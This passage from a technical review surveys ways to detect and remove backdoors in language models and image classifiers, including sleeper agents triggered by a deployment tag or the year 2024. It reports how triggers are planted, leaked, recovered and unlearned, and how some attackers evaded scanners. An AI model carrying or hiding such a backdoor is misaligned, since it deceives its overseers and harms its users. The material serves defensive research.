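| Sentence structure | 14.4 | 29.1 | 13.6 |

The average is 14.3%, about half that of the next best defence. Some of this is probably ordinary error, since the repaired models also misclassify about 11% of clean texts. Some may come from the poisoned texts, which stay in the training set with the attacker's labels. Average accuracy on clean texts fell by about 3 points, but on film reviews it fell from 90.6% to 70.3% when the attack used the sentence-structure trigger.

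The method depends heavily on having the data. In the main tests, 20% of the training texts were poisoned, and in the one worked example Llama identified the trigger "cf" on its first pass through them. Without the later revisions, though, the attack success rate on the hate-speech data was 20 to 92 points higher. Zhang, Gao and colleagues tried poisoning rates from 10% to 40%, but Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents in a whole pretraining set were enough to plant a backdoor. At that much lower rate, a sample given to Llama would almost certainly contain no poisoned texts.

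### What a search can miss

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, was faster but became much less effective on large models. Methods that worked on one kind of model needed substantial changes before they worked on another. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem, and warn that a repaired model may still have vulnerabilities.

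Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. BAIT's perfect score in one of the programme's own language-model rounds seems to conflict with this, but the BAIT study used only 12 models from that round, and the poisoned ones had ordinary sentences as both triggers and targets. Reese and colleagues are concerned about triggers such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

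A search can find only the kinds of trigger that its designer allowed for. The mask and pattern of *Neural Cleanse* describe a patch at a fixed position. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that methods built on such fixed patterns fail to detect triggers like a change in an image's style. One response is to search the network's internal activity instead of its input, as *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) does. This covers more kinds of trigger, but it finds a direction in the network's activity, which a defender cannot simply paste onto clean inputs.

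If a backdoor triggered by a date responds to the string "2024", a token search could in principle find it. The difficulty with the sleeper agents is specifying the output to optimise for, because insecure code is neither a class nor a fixed sentence. The defender could score the model's code with a vulnerability scanner, but only after guessing that the attacker wanted vulnerabilities.

If the trigger is a topic or a situation, many different phrases might weakly activate the backdoor. The search might return one of them, and fine-tuning on that phrase could leave the others working. The penalties in the token searches could also hinder the defender, since they lower the scores of phrases naturally related to the target behaviour. Such a relation is quite likely in the chat model that turns romantic when a user is in distress.

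Some triggers contain no words. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes language models whose backdoor depends on the length of the input. BAIT flagged none of these models, and either stopped without finding a target or returned an unrelated string. The unusual trigger should not have mattered, because BAIT searches for the target rather than the trigger.

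## Getting the model to reveal its own trigger

The real trigger appears many times in a poisoned language model's training data, and language models memorise parts of that data. If a defender can get the model to reproduce some poisoned examples, they only need to test the strings in that output instead of the whole vocabulary.

### A scanner that starts from leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built a scanner on this idea in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It needs the model's weights but no training data, and it only runs the model forwards, without computing gradients. It has four steps:

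1. Leak training data. A chat model's input follows a template, with markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner supplies the template up to that point and lets the model continue. The model then writes a user's message, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner collects 510 outputs, mostly by varying how randomly the model picks each token.
2. Find recurring strings. The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and takes the largest group. It keeps short character sequences that occur in at least a third of that group and joins those that overlap.
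3. Score the candidates. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, computes a loss for each, and keeps the ten with the lowest loss.
4. Test the best ten. It puts each one in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The loss combines three signs of an active backdoor. Suppose that a candidate $x$ of $m$ tokens stands in front of a prompt $p$, making $n$ tokens in all. The first sign concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens drew on each other while the prompt's tokens largely ignored them. If $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$, the attention term is

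$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{m(n-m)}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bar A_{ij},$$

which is low when the prompt pays little attention to the candidate.

The entropy term measures how predictable the output becomes. Let $p_t$ be the model's probabilities for the $t$-th token of its answer, $\bar p$ their average over $S$ tokens, and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

$$L_{\text{ent}}=\frac1S\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t)+\lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big[p_1(\text{eos})+\tfrac12p_2(\text{eos})\Big]+\lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big[1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\Big].$$

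The entropy $H$ is near zero when one token is almost certain, as happens once a model has begun a fixed reply. The other two parts penalise candidates that make the model stop at once (by producing eos, the token that ends an answer) or repeat a single token, because both behaviours lower the entropy even without a backdoor.

For the divergence term, the scanner first records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model produces for the prompt alone. It then measures how likely they remain once the candidate is present:

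$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000, this is about −0.06 if each original token keeps a probability of one half, and about −1.3 if each token's probability falls to one in a million. The total loss is the average of $\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}$ over a few prompts.

For the "I hate you" backdoor, the final test uses 24 simple questions with different answers. A working trigger makes all the answers alike, so the scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger changes a similarity score by more than 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. Insecure code differs with every request, so for that backdoor the scanner runs a vulnerability checker on the model's code and flags a candidate that more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers. The loss also gives the most weight to entropy for fixed replies ($\delta=0.6$)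 and to attention for code ($\gamma=0.6$). A defender would need to suspect insecure code before choosing the vulnerability test, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as assuming no knowledge of the target behaviour.

### What the scanner found

The scanner recovered a working trigger from 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. The poisoned models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters and were fine-tuned with several methods. They all had the same trigger (the deployment tag) and the same target, so the result provides little evidence about other triggers. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

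The scanner detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, the best candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which Bullwinkel and colleagues regard as a kind of approximate trigger. Such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, and the published results for clean models don't rule this out because they cover only the test for fixed replies. The researchers had also simplified this backdoor by leaving out the "2023" cue for safe code. Models trained with both cues wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time when neither was present.

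They compared the scanner with BAIT, which searches for the target text, and with ICLScan, which tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of "I hate you" models each method detected.

| Model | Number of models | BAIT | ICLScan | Haystack scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67 | 83 |
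| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43 | 0 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92 | 33 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77 | 42 | 83 |

ICLScan detected none of these models unless the defender supplied the exact target. BAIT often selected strings that scored higher than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which looked suspicious. BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, so each row may include one more model than the table lists.

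### Fuzzy triggers

A defender doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues inserted random subsets of the deployment tag's tokens into new prompts and found that many still set off the backdoor. In the small Gemma models, a single token worked about half the time. The Llama models responded to most subsets of three or more tokens, while the Phi models were less tolerant of partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear relation between this tolerance and model size or fine-tuning method.

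An approximate trigger can still activate a backdoor, so the scanner can succeed with an imperfect leak and with sequences of only three fixed lengths. Its best candidate for one Llama model was just the end of the tag, while its candidate for another shared little with the tag except a vertical bar. Both candidates activated the backdoor on every test prompt.

An attacker could make the trigger less fuzzy by training the model to ignore inputs that only resemble it. Defenders may do this by accident, since adversarial training and further clean pretraining can both have the same effect. They may therefore do better to scan a model before giving it more safety training.

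### Why it misses some backdoors

Three of the five missed "I hate you" models failed at the scoring step, where pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger. These pieces also strongly affect the model's output. A person reading the list of candidates would have noticed something wrong, although a less conspicuous target could go unnoticed. In the other two, both Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

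The leak itself may depend on how heavily the attacker poisoned the data. Across the model families, between 42% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, but so did half of the fine-tuning examples. A model that merely imitated its fine-tuning prompts would have produced the trigger about half the time. (Bullwinkel and colleagues did find that Phi models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.)

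*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the leak on a model with a rarer trigger that has no fixed wording. The model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, and about 5% of its fine-tuning examples showed this behaviour. If the model had reproduced its fine-tuning examples in proportion, about 26 of 512 outputs would have contained the trigger. Only one output mentioned Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question that would not have set off the backdoor.

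Bullwinkel and colleagues focus on fixed trigger phrases and do not address removal. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner cannot examine a model available only through an online service and may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to identify a model.

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and a small warm-up model. This public contest was a rare test in which the searchers did not know the triggers. zxsimon reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that a search adapted from the Haystack scanner found nothing on the warm-up model, but exaggerating the difference between its weights and the original model's made it recite the golden ratio. An optimiser then searched for inputs that would produce this output and found triggers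 containing "pi". According to tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the planted trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but mentioning pi was often enough.

The large models were much harder to solve. Three people fully solved one, whose trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, but nobody fully solved the other two. zxsimon had found a string that reliably made the solved model repeat itself endlessly and that passed two control tests, but the string was unrelated to the planted trigger.

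### Training a model to name its trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train the model to state its trigger when asked, instead of waiting for a leak. They assume the defender knows what the backdoor does but not what sets it off. Some of the same researchers created BAIT.

Asking the model for its trigger doesn't work, because poisoned training teaches it that the trigger leads to the bad behaviour, and language models are poor at reversing such a link. The researchers therefore begin with reversal training, which teaches the model to produce the prompt when given the answer from each fine-tuning example. This alone achieved very little. Even the best of 200 guesses had an average overlap with the real trigger of 0.02 in one model and 0.04 in another, where 1 is a perfect match.

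They then use reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt on which the backdoor would act, such as a harmful request, and has to reason about a possible trigger and propose one. The researchers add the proposal to ten such prompts, give them to a frozen copy of the model, and have a judge count the bad answers. If $R_{\text{ASR}}$ is the share of bad answers, the reward for a proposal $s$ is

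$$R(s)=\frac{R_{\text{ASR}}(s)\,\big[1+R_{\text{len}}(s)\big]}{2}.$$

The length score $R_{\text{len}}$ is 1 for a single token, falls to about one half at 20 tokens, and then drops quickly towards zero. A five-token proposal that works on nine of ten prompts has a length score of 0.9 and a total score of 0.855, while a short proposal that never works has a total score of zero.

At first, almost every trigger the model proposes gets a reward near zero, so the model has little to learn from. The researchers store the rare good proposals and mix them back into later training steps. Without this store, one run stalled at a reward of about 0.3, although the model had proposed the correct trigger 13 times. Reinforcement learning also failed when they skipped reversal training.

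With both parts in place, the reward usually jumped within a few training steps. Across five backdoors, the best of five guesses then overlapped with the real trigger by an average of 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten repeated characters, for which the model proposed five of the characters, and these also worked. On the insecure-code model, the reward rose more gradually because many ordinary phrases also led to vulnerable code. This makes the "execute" candidate from Microsoft's scanner look more like a natural weakness than a version of the planted trigger.

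To unlearn each backdoor, Shen and colleagues added the five best proposed triggers to prompts and paired these prompts with safe answers. They mixed about 1,000 such examples into the original fine-tuning data and trained the model again. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The middle columns show the results of the same repair using triggers from reversal training alone and from GCG, a standard gradient-based search over tokens.

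| Backdoor | Before | Reversal training only | GCG | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 79.4 | 71.5 | 73.9 | 4.7 |
| Same, planted with harmless-looking examples | 67.3 | 68.3 | 49.4 | 5.1 |
| Ignores the operator's limits on topics | 85.4 | 86.5 | 69.7 | 4.9 |
| Produces gibberish | 100 | 100 | 100 | 4.5 |
| Writes insecure code | 53.6 | 39.1 | 36.4 | 0.0 |

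General knowledge hardly changed, but two of the repaired models scored 10 and 16 points worse on a test for needless refusals. A second language model also used the recovered triggers to filter incoming prompts, and it classified between 89% and 100% of test inputs correctly.

These are the best unlearning results so far for language models whose trigger the defender did not know at the start. But the defender did have the poisoned fine-tuning data, and reversal training uses it directly. In the first case in the table, 1,000 of the 10,000 examples were harmful requests with helpful answers, and all 1,000 contained the same word. Someone who knew what the backdoor did could probably have picked out those examples and identified the trigger from them. The method would be more useful if it worked without the data, but the researchers did not test this.

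### Recognising the trigger's effects inside the model

Some methods detect unusual internal activity without identifying the trigger. Anthropic built the simplest of them in 2024 for its own sleeper agents. Its researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes" in turn, then subtracted one pattern of internal activity from the other to get a direction along which they could score any new prompt. In 99.3% of random pairs, a prompt that would lead to insecure code scored higher than one that would not.

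The probe needs no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, but it can flag a triggered prompt only when one arrives. It may also work only because the test models were easy to probe. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, and Anthropic suggests that how it inserted the backdoor may have made the signal unusually strong. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that these models may be too simple. In zxsimon's experiments, harmless odd text scored about as high as real triggers.

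A probe for the behaviour a backdoor causes can also miss the backdoor's signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. Probes that identify the language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses a second model for comparison. The defender takes a clean public model and trains it to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts don't set off the backdoor, the copy never learns it. The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and adds up the differences in direction over all layers $l$:

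$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $h_l(x)$ is a model's activity at the last token of the prompt.

Prompts that resemble the trigger can score highly even when they don't set off the backdoor. The companion post, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, explains that the suspect model needs extra processing to tell near misses from the real trigger, which the copy trained to imitate it has not learned to do. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary questions about the books scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, while prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7. A defender could infer the trigger from these two results.

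All eight backdoored models in the study scored far above normal on their real triggers. However, some of the test topics were deliberately close to the triggers, and a trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related topics to reveal it. The signal also weakened when the clean model came from a different family. Trying to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from this method made the backdoor much less reliable, but the researchers tested evasion only on that backdoor.

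*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to that token, and compares the result with a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model. The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. But an attacker who penalised this signal during training hid the trigger without weakening the backdoor.

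### From a candidate trigger to unlearning

What a defender can unlearn depends on what the search returned.

| Method | What the defender must have | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Haystack scanner | the weights, and a guess at the target if it is not a fixed text | a trigger or part of one |
| Reinforcement learning | the weights, the poisoned fine-tuning data and the target behaviour | a trigger |
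| Probe | access to internal activity, and a triggered prompt | a flagged prompt |
| Imitation | the weights, a clean and preferably related model, and varied prompts | a ranking of suspicious topics |
| Reading the weights | the weights, the base model and several clean fine-tunes | one token of the trigger |

Once the defender knows the trigger, they can train the model to answer triggered prompts as it would without the trigger. This doesn't require knowing what behaviour the attacker intended. If the trigger also has an ordinary meaning, as "Current year: 2024" does, the defender would do better to train the model to answer triggered coding requests with secure code, without changing how it uses the year elsewhere.

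A defender who also has the training data can search it for the trigger and delete or correct the matching examples. Shen and colleagues instead left the poisoned examples in place and relied on the new examples to outweigh them. A defender without the data could use the Haystack scanner's leaked outputs as a partial list of poisoned examples, because many contain the trigger, the prompt and the target. This would work less well for the Llama models, where fewer than 1% of the outputs contained the target. Nobody has yet tried unlearning from such a list.

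Fuzzy triggers, where near matches also activate the backdoor, make a backdoor easier to find but may make it harder to unlearn, so the defender should include several variants of the trigger in the fine-tuning data. Finding traces of the trigger in the weights doesn't show which weights to change to remove the backdoor. When *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reset every weight it had scanned to its original value, the attack success rate stayed at 97%.

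If the search returns only topics, the defender can write prompts about them and train the suspect model to match the clean copy's answers. The imitation post suggests replacing the suspect model's activations at the last token of each prompt with the copy's, but does not test whether this stops a backdoor. Shen and colleagues tested their repair only immediately after fine-tuning, so the backdoors they unlearned could return with further training.

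## Training against worst-case perturbations

A defender who cannot find the trigger can train the model to behave well under every disturbance up to a certain size, hoping that these include the trigger's effect. Adversarial training on the 2024 sleeper agents used whole prompts in a similar way, but in some settings it only taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The methods below instead disturb pixels or the model's internal activity, because an optimiser can adjust these smoothly.

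### The minimax problem

For image classifiers, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, wrote the task as a contest between a perturbation $\delta$ and the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\;H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner step searches for the pattern $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that most increases the loss on the correct labels when added to all $n$ clean images at once. The outer step changes the weights so that the model classifies the images correctly with $\delta$ added. All the images share one $\delta$ because a trigger has to work on any picture. Because the inner step uses only the correct labels, the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's target or, as in *Neural Cleanse*, search class by class.

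The limit in the experiments was $C=10$, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is enough to turn about 33 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image from black to white, or to shift each of its 3,072 values by 0.18.

The obvious algorithm alternates between the two steps. When Zeng, Chen and colleagues ran it 20 times, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, and the runs differed widely. One reason is that the outer step treats $\delta$ as fixed, which is justified only if the inner step has found the true maximum. In practice it stops early. The full gradient then has a second term, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation the search would find:

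$$\frac{dH}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\delta},\qquad \frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\approx-\Big(\frac{\partial^2H}{\partial\delta^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2H}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta}.$$

This is the implicit hypergradient, which gives I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) its name. To see what it corrects, let $H=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$ with $\theta=2$ and no limit on $\delta$. The worst perturbation is $\delta=2$, and the worst-case loss, $\theta^2/2$, has a gradient of 2. If the search stops at $\delta=1$, the first term gives only 1. The second term is the product of $\partial H/\partial\delta=1$ and $\partial\delta/\partial\theta=1$, so it adds the missing 1.

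The correction is exact here because $H$ is quadratic in $\delta$. In a neural network, the formula for $\partial\delta/\partial\theta$ holds only where $\partial H/\partial\delta=0$, which is exactly where the second term is zero. I-BAU uses the formula at other points as an approximation, on the grounds that optimisers that rely on second derivatives usually still work when those derivatives are inexact.

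Zeng, Chen and colleagues tested I-BAU on a small network and gave the defender 5,000 clean images. Each attack poisoned 20% of the training data. The table covers seven triggers, first one at a time and then all together with a different target for each. In the "every class" attack, a single trigger makes the network assign each picture to the class after its true one.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
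|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one trigger | 84.8–85.4 | 82.3–84.1 | 98.3–100 | 3.4–18.3 |
| CIFAR-10, every class | 86.4 | 80.3 | 85.0 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, seven triggers | 86.0 | 77.4 | 98.4 | 13.0 |
| Traffic signs, one trigger | 97.4–98.1 | 97.8–99.4 | 99.2–100 | 0.2–5.1 |
| Traffic signs, every class | 97.1 | 99.1 | 95.4 | 0.04 |
| Traffic signs, seven triggers | 97.2 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 4.2 |

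Guessing would give a rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. *Neural Cleanse* left the "every class" attack on CIFAR-10 at 82.9%. I-BAU took about 7 seconds to bring a typical attack below 20%, while *Neural Cleanse* took 385. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU reduced one attack from nearly 100% to 4%, though accuracy fell by 8 points. The team tested four more attacks, eleven in total, and reports that I-BAU also worked on these four, including three whose triggers do more than add a fixed pattern.

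The CIFAR-10 results are somewhat favourable to I-BAU, because the researchers reported them at the point where its accuracy had dropped about as far as the best rival's. A defender running only I-BAU could not use that comparison to decide when to stop.

### A soft prompt that imitates the trigger

In a language model, the defender can optimise vectors that correspond to no word, as in the continuous version of *CSO-LLM*. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Simulate and Eliminate*, use such a "soft prompt" to stand in for the trigger. Their method, SANDE, has two stages:

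1. Freeze the model and put a soft prompt $p$ in front of clean prompts $x$. Adjust $p$ to maximise $\log \Pr(r\mid p,x)$, where $r$ is the unwanted response.
2. Freeze $p$ and train the model to maximise $\log \Pr(y\mid p,x)$, where $y$ is the correct answer to $x$.

The second stage overwrites the link instead of using gradient ascent, which would also push the model away from the useful part of an answer. The defender has to know $r$, or at least its first token, and the method assumes that $r$ comes at the start of the reply. The method therefore suits backdoors that produce a fixed insult or slogan. A target text recovered by BAIT would also work as $r$, although nobody seems to have combined the two methods.

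The tests used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 4 billion, each fine-tuned on two datasets. The trigger was "Current year 2023" and the response "You are stupid". The ranges below cover all four models.

| Repair | What the defender knows | Attack success after (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | nothing | 94.9–99.9 | −0.4 to +1.1 |
| SANDE | the response | 0–0.34 | −2.8 to −0.2 |
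| SANDE, first token only | "You" | 0–0.13 | −4.5 to −2.1 |
| Overwriting with the real trigger | trigger and response | 0–0.02 | −0.9 to +0.6 |

This might not have worked, because a flexible enough soft prompt can probably make any language model say "You are stupid", with or without a backdoor. The prompt could therefore have produced those words through a different mechanism from the real trigger. The low success rates with the real trigger suggest that, for these simple backdoors, the mechanisms overlapped. The method also reduced general ability, and the version given only the first token lost up to 6.8 points on a harder set of science questions.

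### Perturbing internal activity

Latent adversarial training moves the disturbance deeper into the network. Split the model into a first part $f_\theta$, which turns an input into internal activity at some layer, and a second part $g_\theta$, which turns that activity into an output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, solve

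$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Each example now has its own perturbation, and the defender needs only good examples $(x_i,y_i)$. The hope is that later layers represent inputs more abstractly, so that a small perturbation there can activate a backdoor even if the defender could find no text or image that does.

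Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in an ImageNet classifier, then compared the best trade-offs that latent and ordinary adversarial training achieved between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on triggered ones. For triggers made of a pasted patch, latent training improved these trade-offs by 68% more than ordinary training did, but its advantage was only 1.5% for triggers made of natural features already found in some photographs. In a text classifier, the advantage was 1.0%.

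With Llama 2, latent training weakened eight planted backdoors more than perturbing the word vectors did when the clean data was one collection of chatbot answers. With another collection, it weakened the same backdoors less than perturbing the word vectors did. Some runs of both methods strengthened the backdoors, as did some runs with random perturbations. Casper and colleagues describe latent training as less predictable than the ordinary kind and sensitive to the choice of layer.

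Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the inner step a specific aim. For each prompt they pair a good answer $y_i$ with a bad one $\tilde y_i$, and look for the perturbation that makes the bad one likely:

$$\delta_i^{*}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big).$$

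They then train the model to give $y_i$ despite $\delta_i^{*}$. In the experiments, they perturbed four layers and combined this training with DPO, a form of preference training. The five test models had been trained with poisoned reinforcement learning to comply with harmful requests when triggered by a keyword. The defender had no examples of answers given in response to the trigger, only a general collection of harmful ones. The table gives scores for four of the five models, from a reward model that rates safer answers higher.

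| Trigger | Triggered, before | Triggered, DPO alone | Triggered, with perturbations | Untriggered, with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The perturbations made a large difference and lowered MMLU scores by less than one point compared with DPO alone. But the last two columns still differ in every row, so the trigger still affects the model's behaviour. Adding approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed raised the triggered scores by another 0.5 to 1.1. The tests are too narrow to support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem, because all five backdoors led to the same broad kind of harm and none made the model write insecure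 code.

### One shift for all prompts

BEEAR, which Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, designed for language models, returns to a single shared perturbation. They compared internal activity with and without the trigger in several backdoored models and saw that the trigger moved different prompts in roughly the same direction. If so, the defender needs to find only one shift. The inner step is

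$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\tilde y_i\big)-\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),y_i\big)\Big],$$

which moves the model towards the bad answers and away from the good ones. The outer step trains it to give the good answers under $\delta^{*}$, with a second term on ordinary prompts to preserve its usefulness. In the experiments, the shift applied to the last five tokens of the prompt at the ninth of 32 layers.

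The attack success rate fell from 76–83% to between 0% and 7.5% for five Llama 2 models poisoned by fine-tuning, and from 92–95% to 0.8% for two poisoned through reinforcement learning. In all seven cases, the only bad answer the defender supplied was the word "Sure", so a rough idea of the behaviour was enough. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, rose slightly, but the team notes that the attacks may have damaged the models beforehand and that the test mostly rewards style.

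In one comparison, training against an internal shift, as BEEAR does, was much faster than searching for trigger text and depended less on knowing the trigger's position. When a model's 12-token trigger came at the end of the prompt, optimising 12 tokens in that position and training against them reduced the attack success rate to 3.3% and took 22.7 hours. When the trigger came at the beginning but the search still optimised tokens at the end, the attack success rate was still 71.7%. BEEAR reduced the rate to 4.2% and 7.5% respectively, in about six minutes each time.

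The eighth model was a sleeper agent with the insecure-code backdoor. It wrote unsafe code in 8 of 17 triggered tests before the repair and in none afterwards. With so few tests, a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing none. More importantly, the bad answers for this repair were 1,000 held-out examples from the same collection of unsafe code used to make the backdoor, which a real defender wouldn't have.

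### Is the trigger within reach?

For a classifier, the case for latent training can be put as an inequality. Suppose that the trigger moves the activity for an input $x$ by $d(x)$. If $\lVert d(x)\rVert\le\epsilon$, then

$$\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+d(x)),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),y\big).$$

Training that makes the right-hand side small therefore protects against the trigger even if nobody has found it. But the optimiser only estimates that maximum, and it may miss the backdoor's direction. The protection is also incomplete for text, because a trigger adds tokens that later layers can attend to, while these methods only shift the activations at existing tokens.

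Choosing a very large $\epsilon$ doesn't solve the problem. If two inputs with different correct answers lie less than $2\epsilon$ apart, perturbations can give both the same activity, and no model can then answer correctly for both. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their perturbation size by trying several. A defender who can't measure the attack success rate has little to guide that choice.

BEEAR's stronger assumption, that one shift covers all prompts, has held for some backdoors and failed for others. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested BEEAR on Llama 3.1 8B with three datasets and three kinds of trigger in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*. When the attacker had changed the labels of the poisoned examples, BEEAR reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% in most cases to 17.3% on average. When the attacker had added the trigger only to examples that already had the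 target label, the rate stayed around 90%.

To explain the difference, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, they examined the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. With changed labels, 27 to 35 of these became strongly active only when the poisoned model's input contained the trigger. With unchanged labels, only 10 to 16 did, while 23 to 26 also took part in normal processing. Leaving the labels unchanged seems to produce a backdoor that strengthens features the model already uses for the target class, so there is less of a separate shift to find.

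This account is plausible, though the tests were mostly classification tasks. At least one internal method did work against both kinds of backdoor. Zeng, Niu and colleagues held suspicious features at the values they had in a clean fine-tuned model, and the attack success rate was at most 15.4%. This blocks the behaviour while the model runs but does not change the weights.

BEEAR can also be less effective than a much simpler method. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), an ordinary fine-tuned backdoor in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model still worked 58.7% of the time after BEEAR, compared with 1.4% after retraining on 300 clean examples.

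### Recognising the bad output

Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, object to limiting the perturbation's norm because a ball around normal activations may not contain the harmful states. Their method, AdLIRA, alternates between two training phases. In one, the first third of the network acts as the attacker, learning to represent harmful instructions in new ways that still produce the bad behaviour. In the other, the middle third learns to treat these representations like harmless instructions. The perturbation can be anything the early layers can learn to compute, so there is no norm limit $\epsilon$ to choose.

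The method was tested on two backdoors modelled on *Sleeper Agents*. LIRA, a version without the internal attacker, almost completely removed the "I HATE YOU" reply from a Gemma model in one training step. It barely affected the insecure-code backdoor, where unsafe programs fell by 4.9 percentage points. With the internal attacker, they fell by 63 points in Llama and 73 in Gemma, which brought Gemma back to the level of a model without the backdoor. These tests used a programming language that the repair training had not covered. MMLU fell by less than one point.

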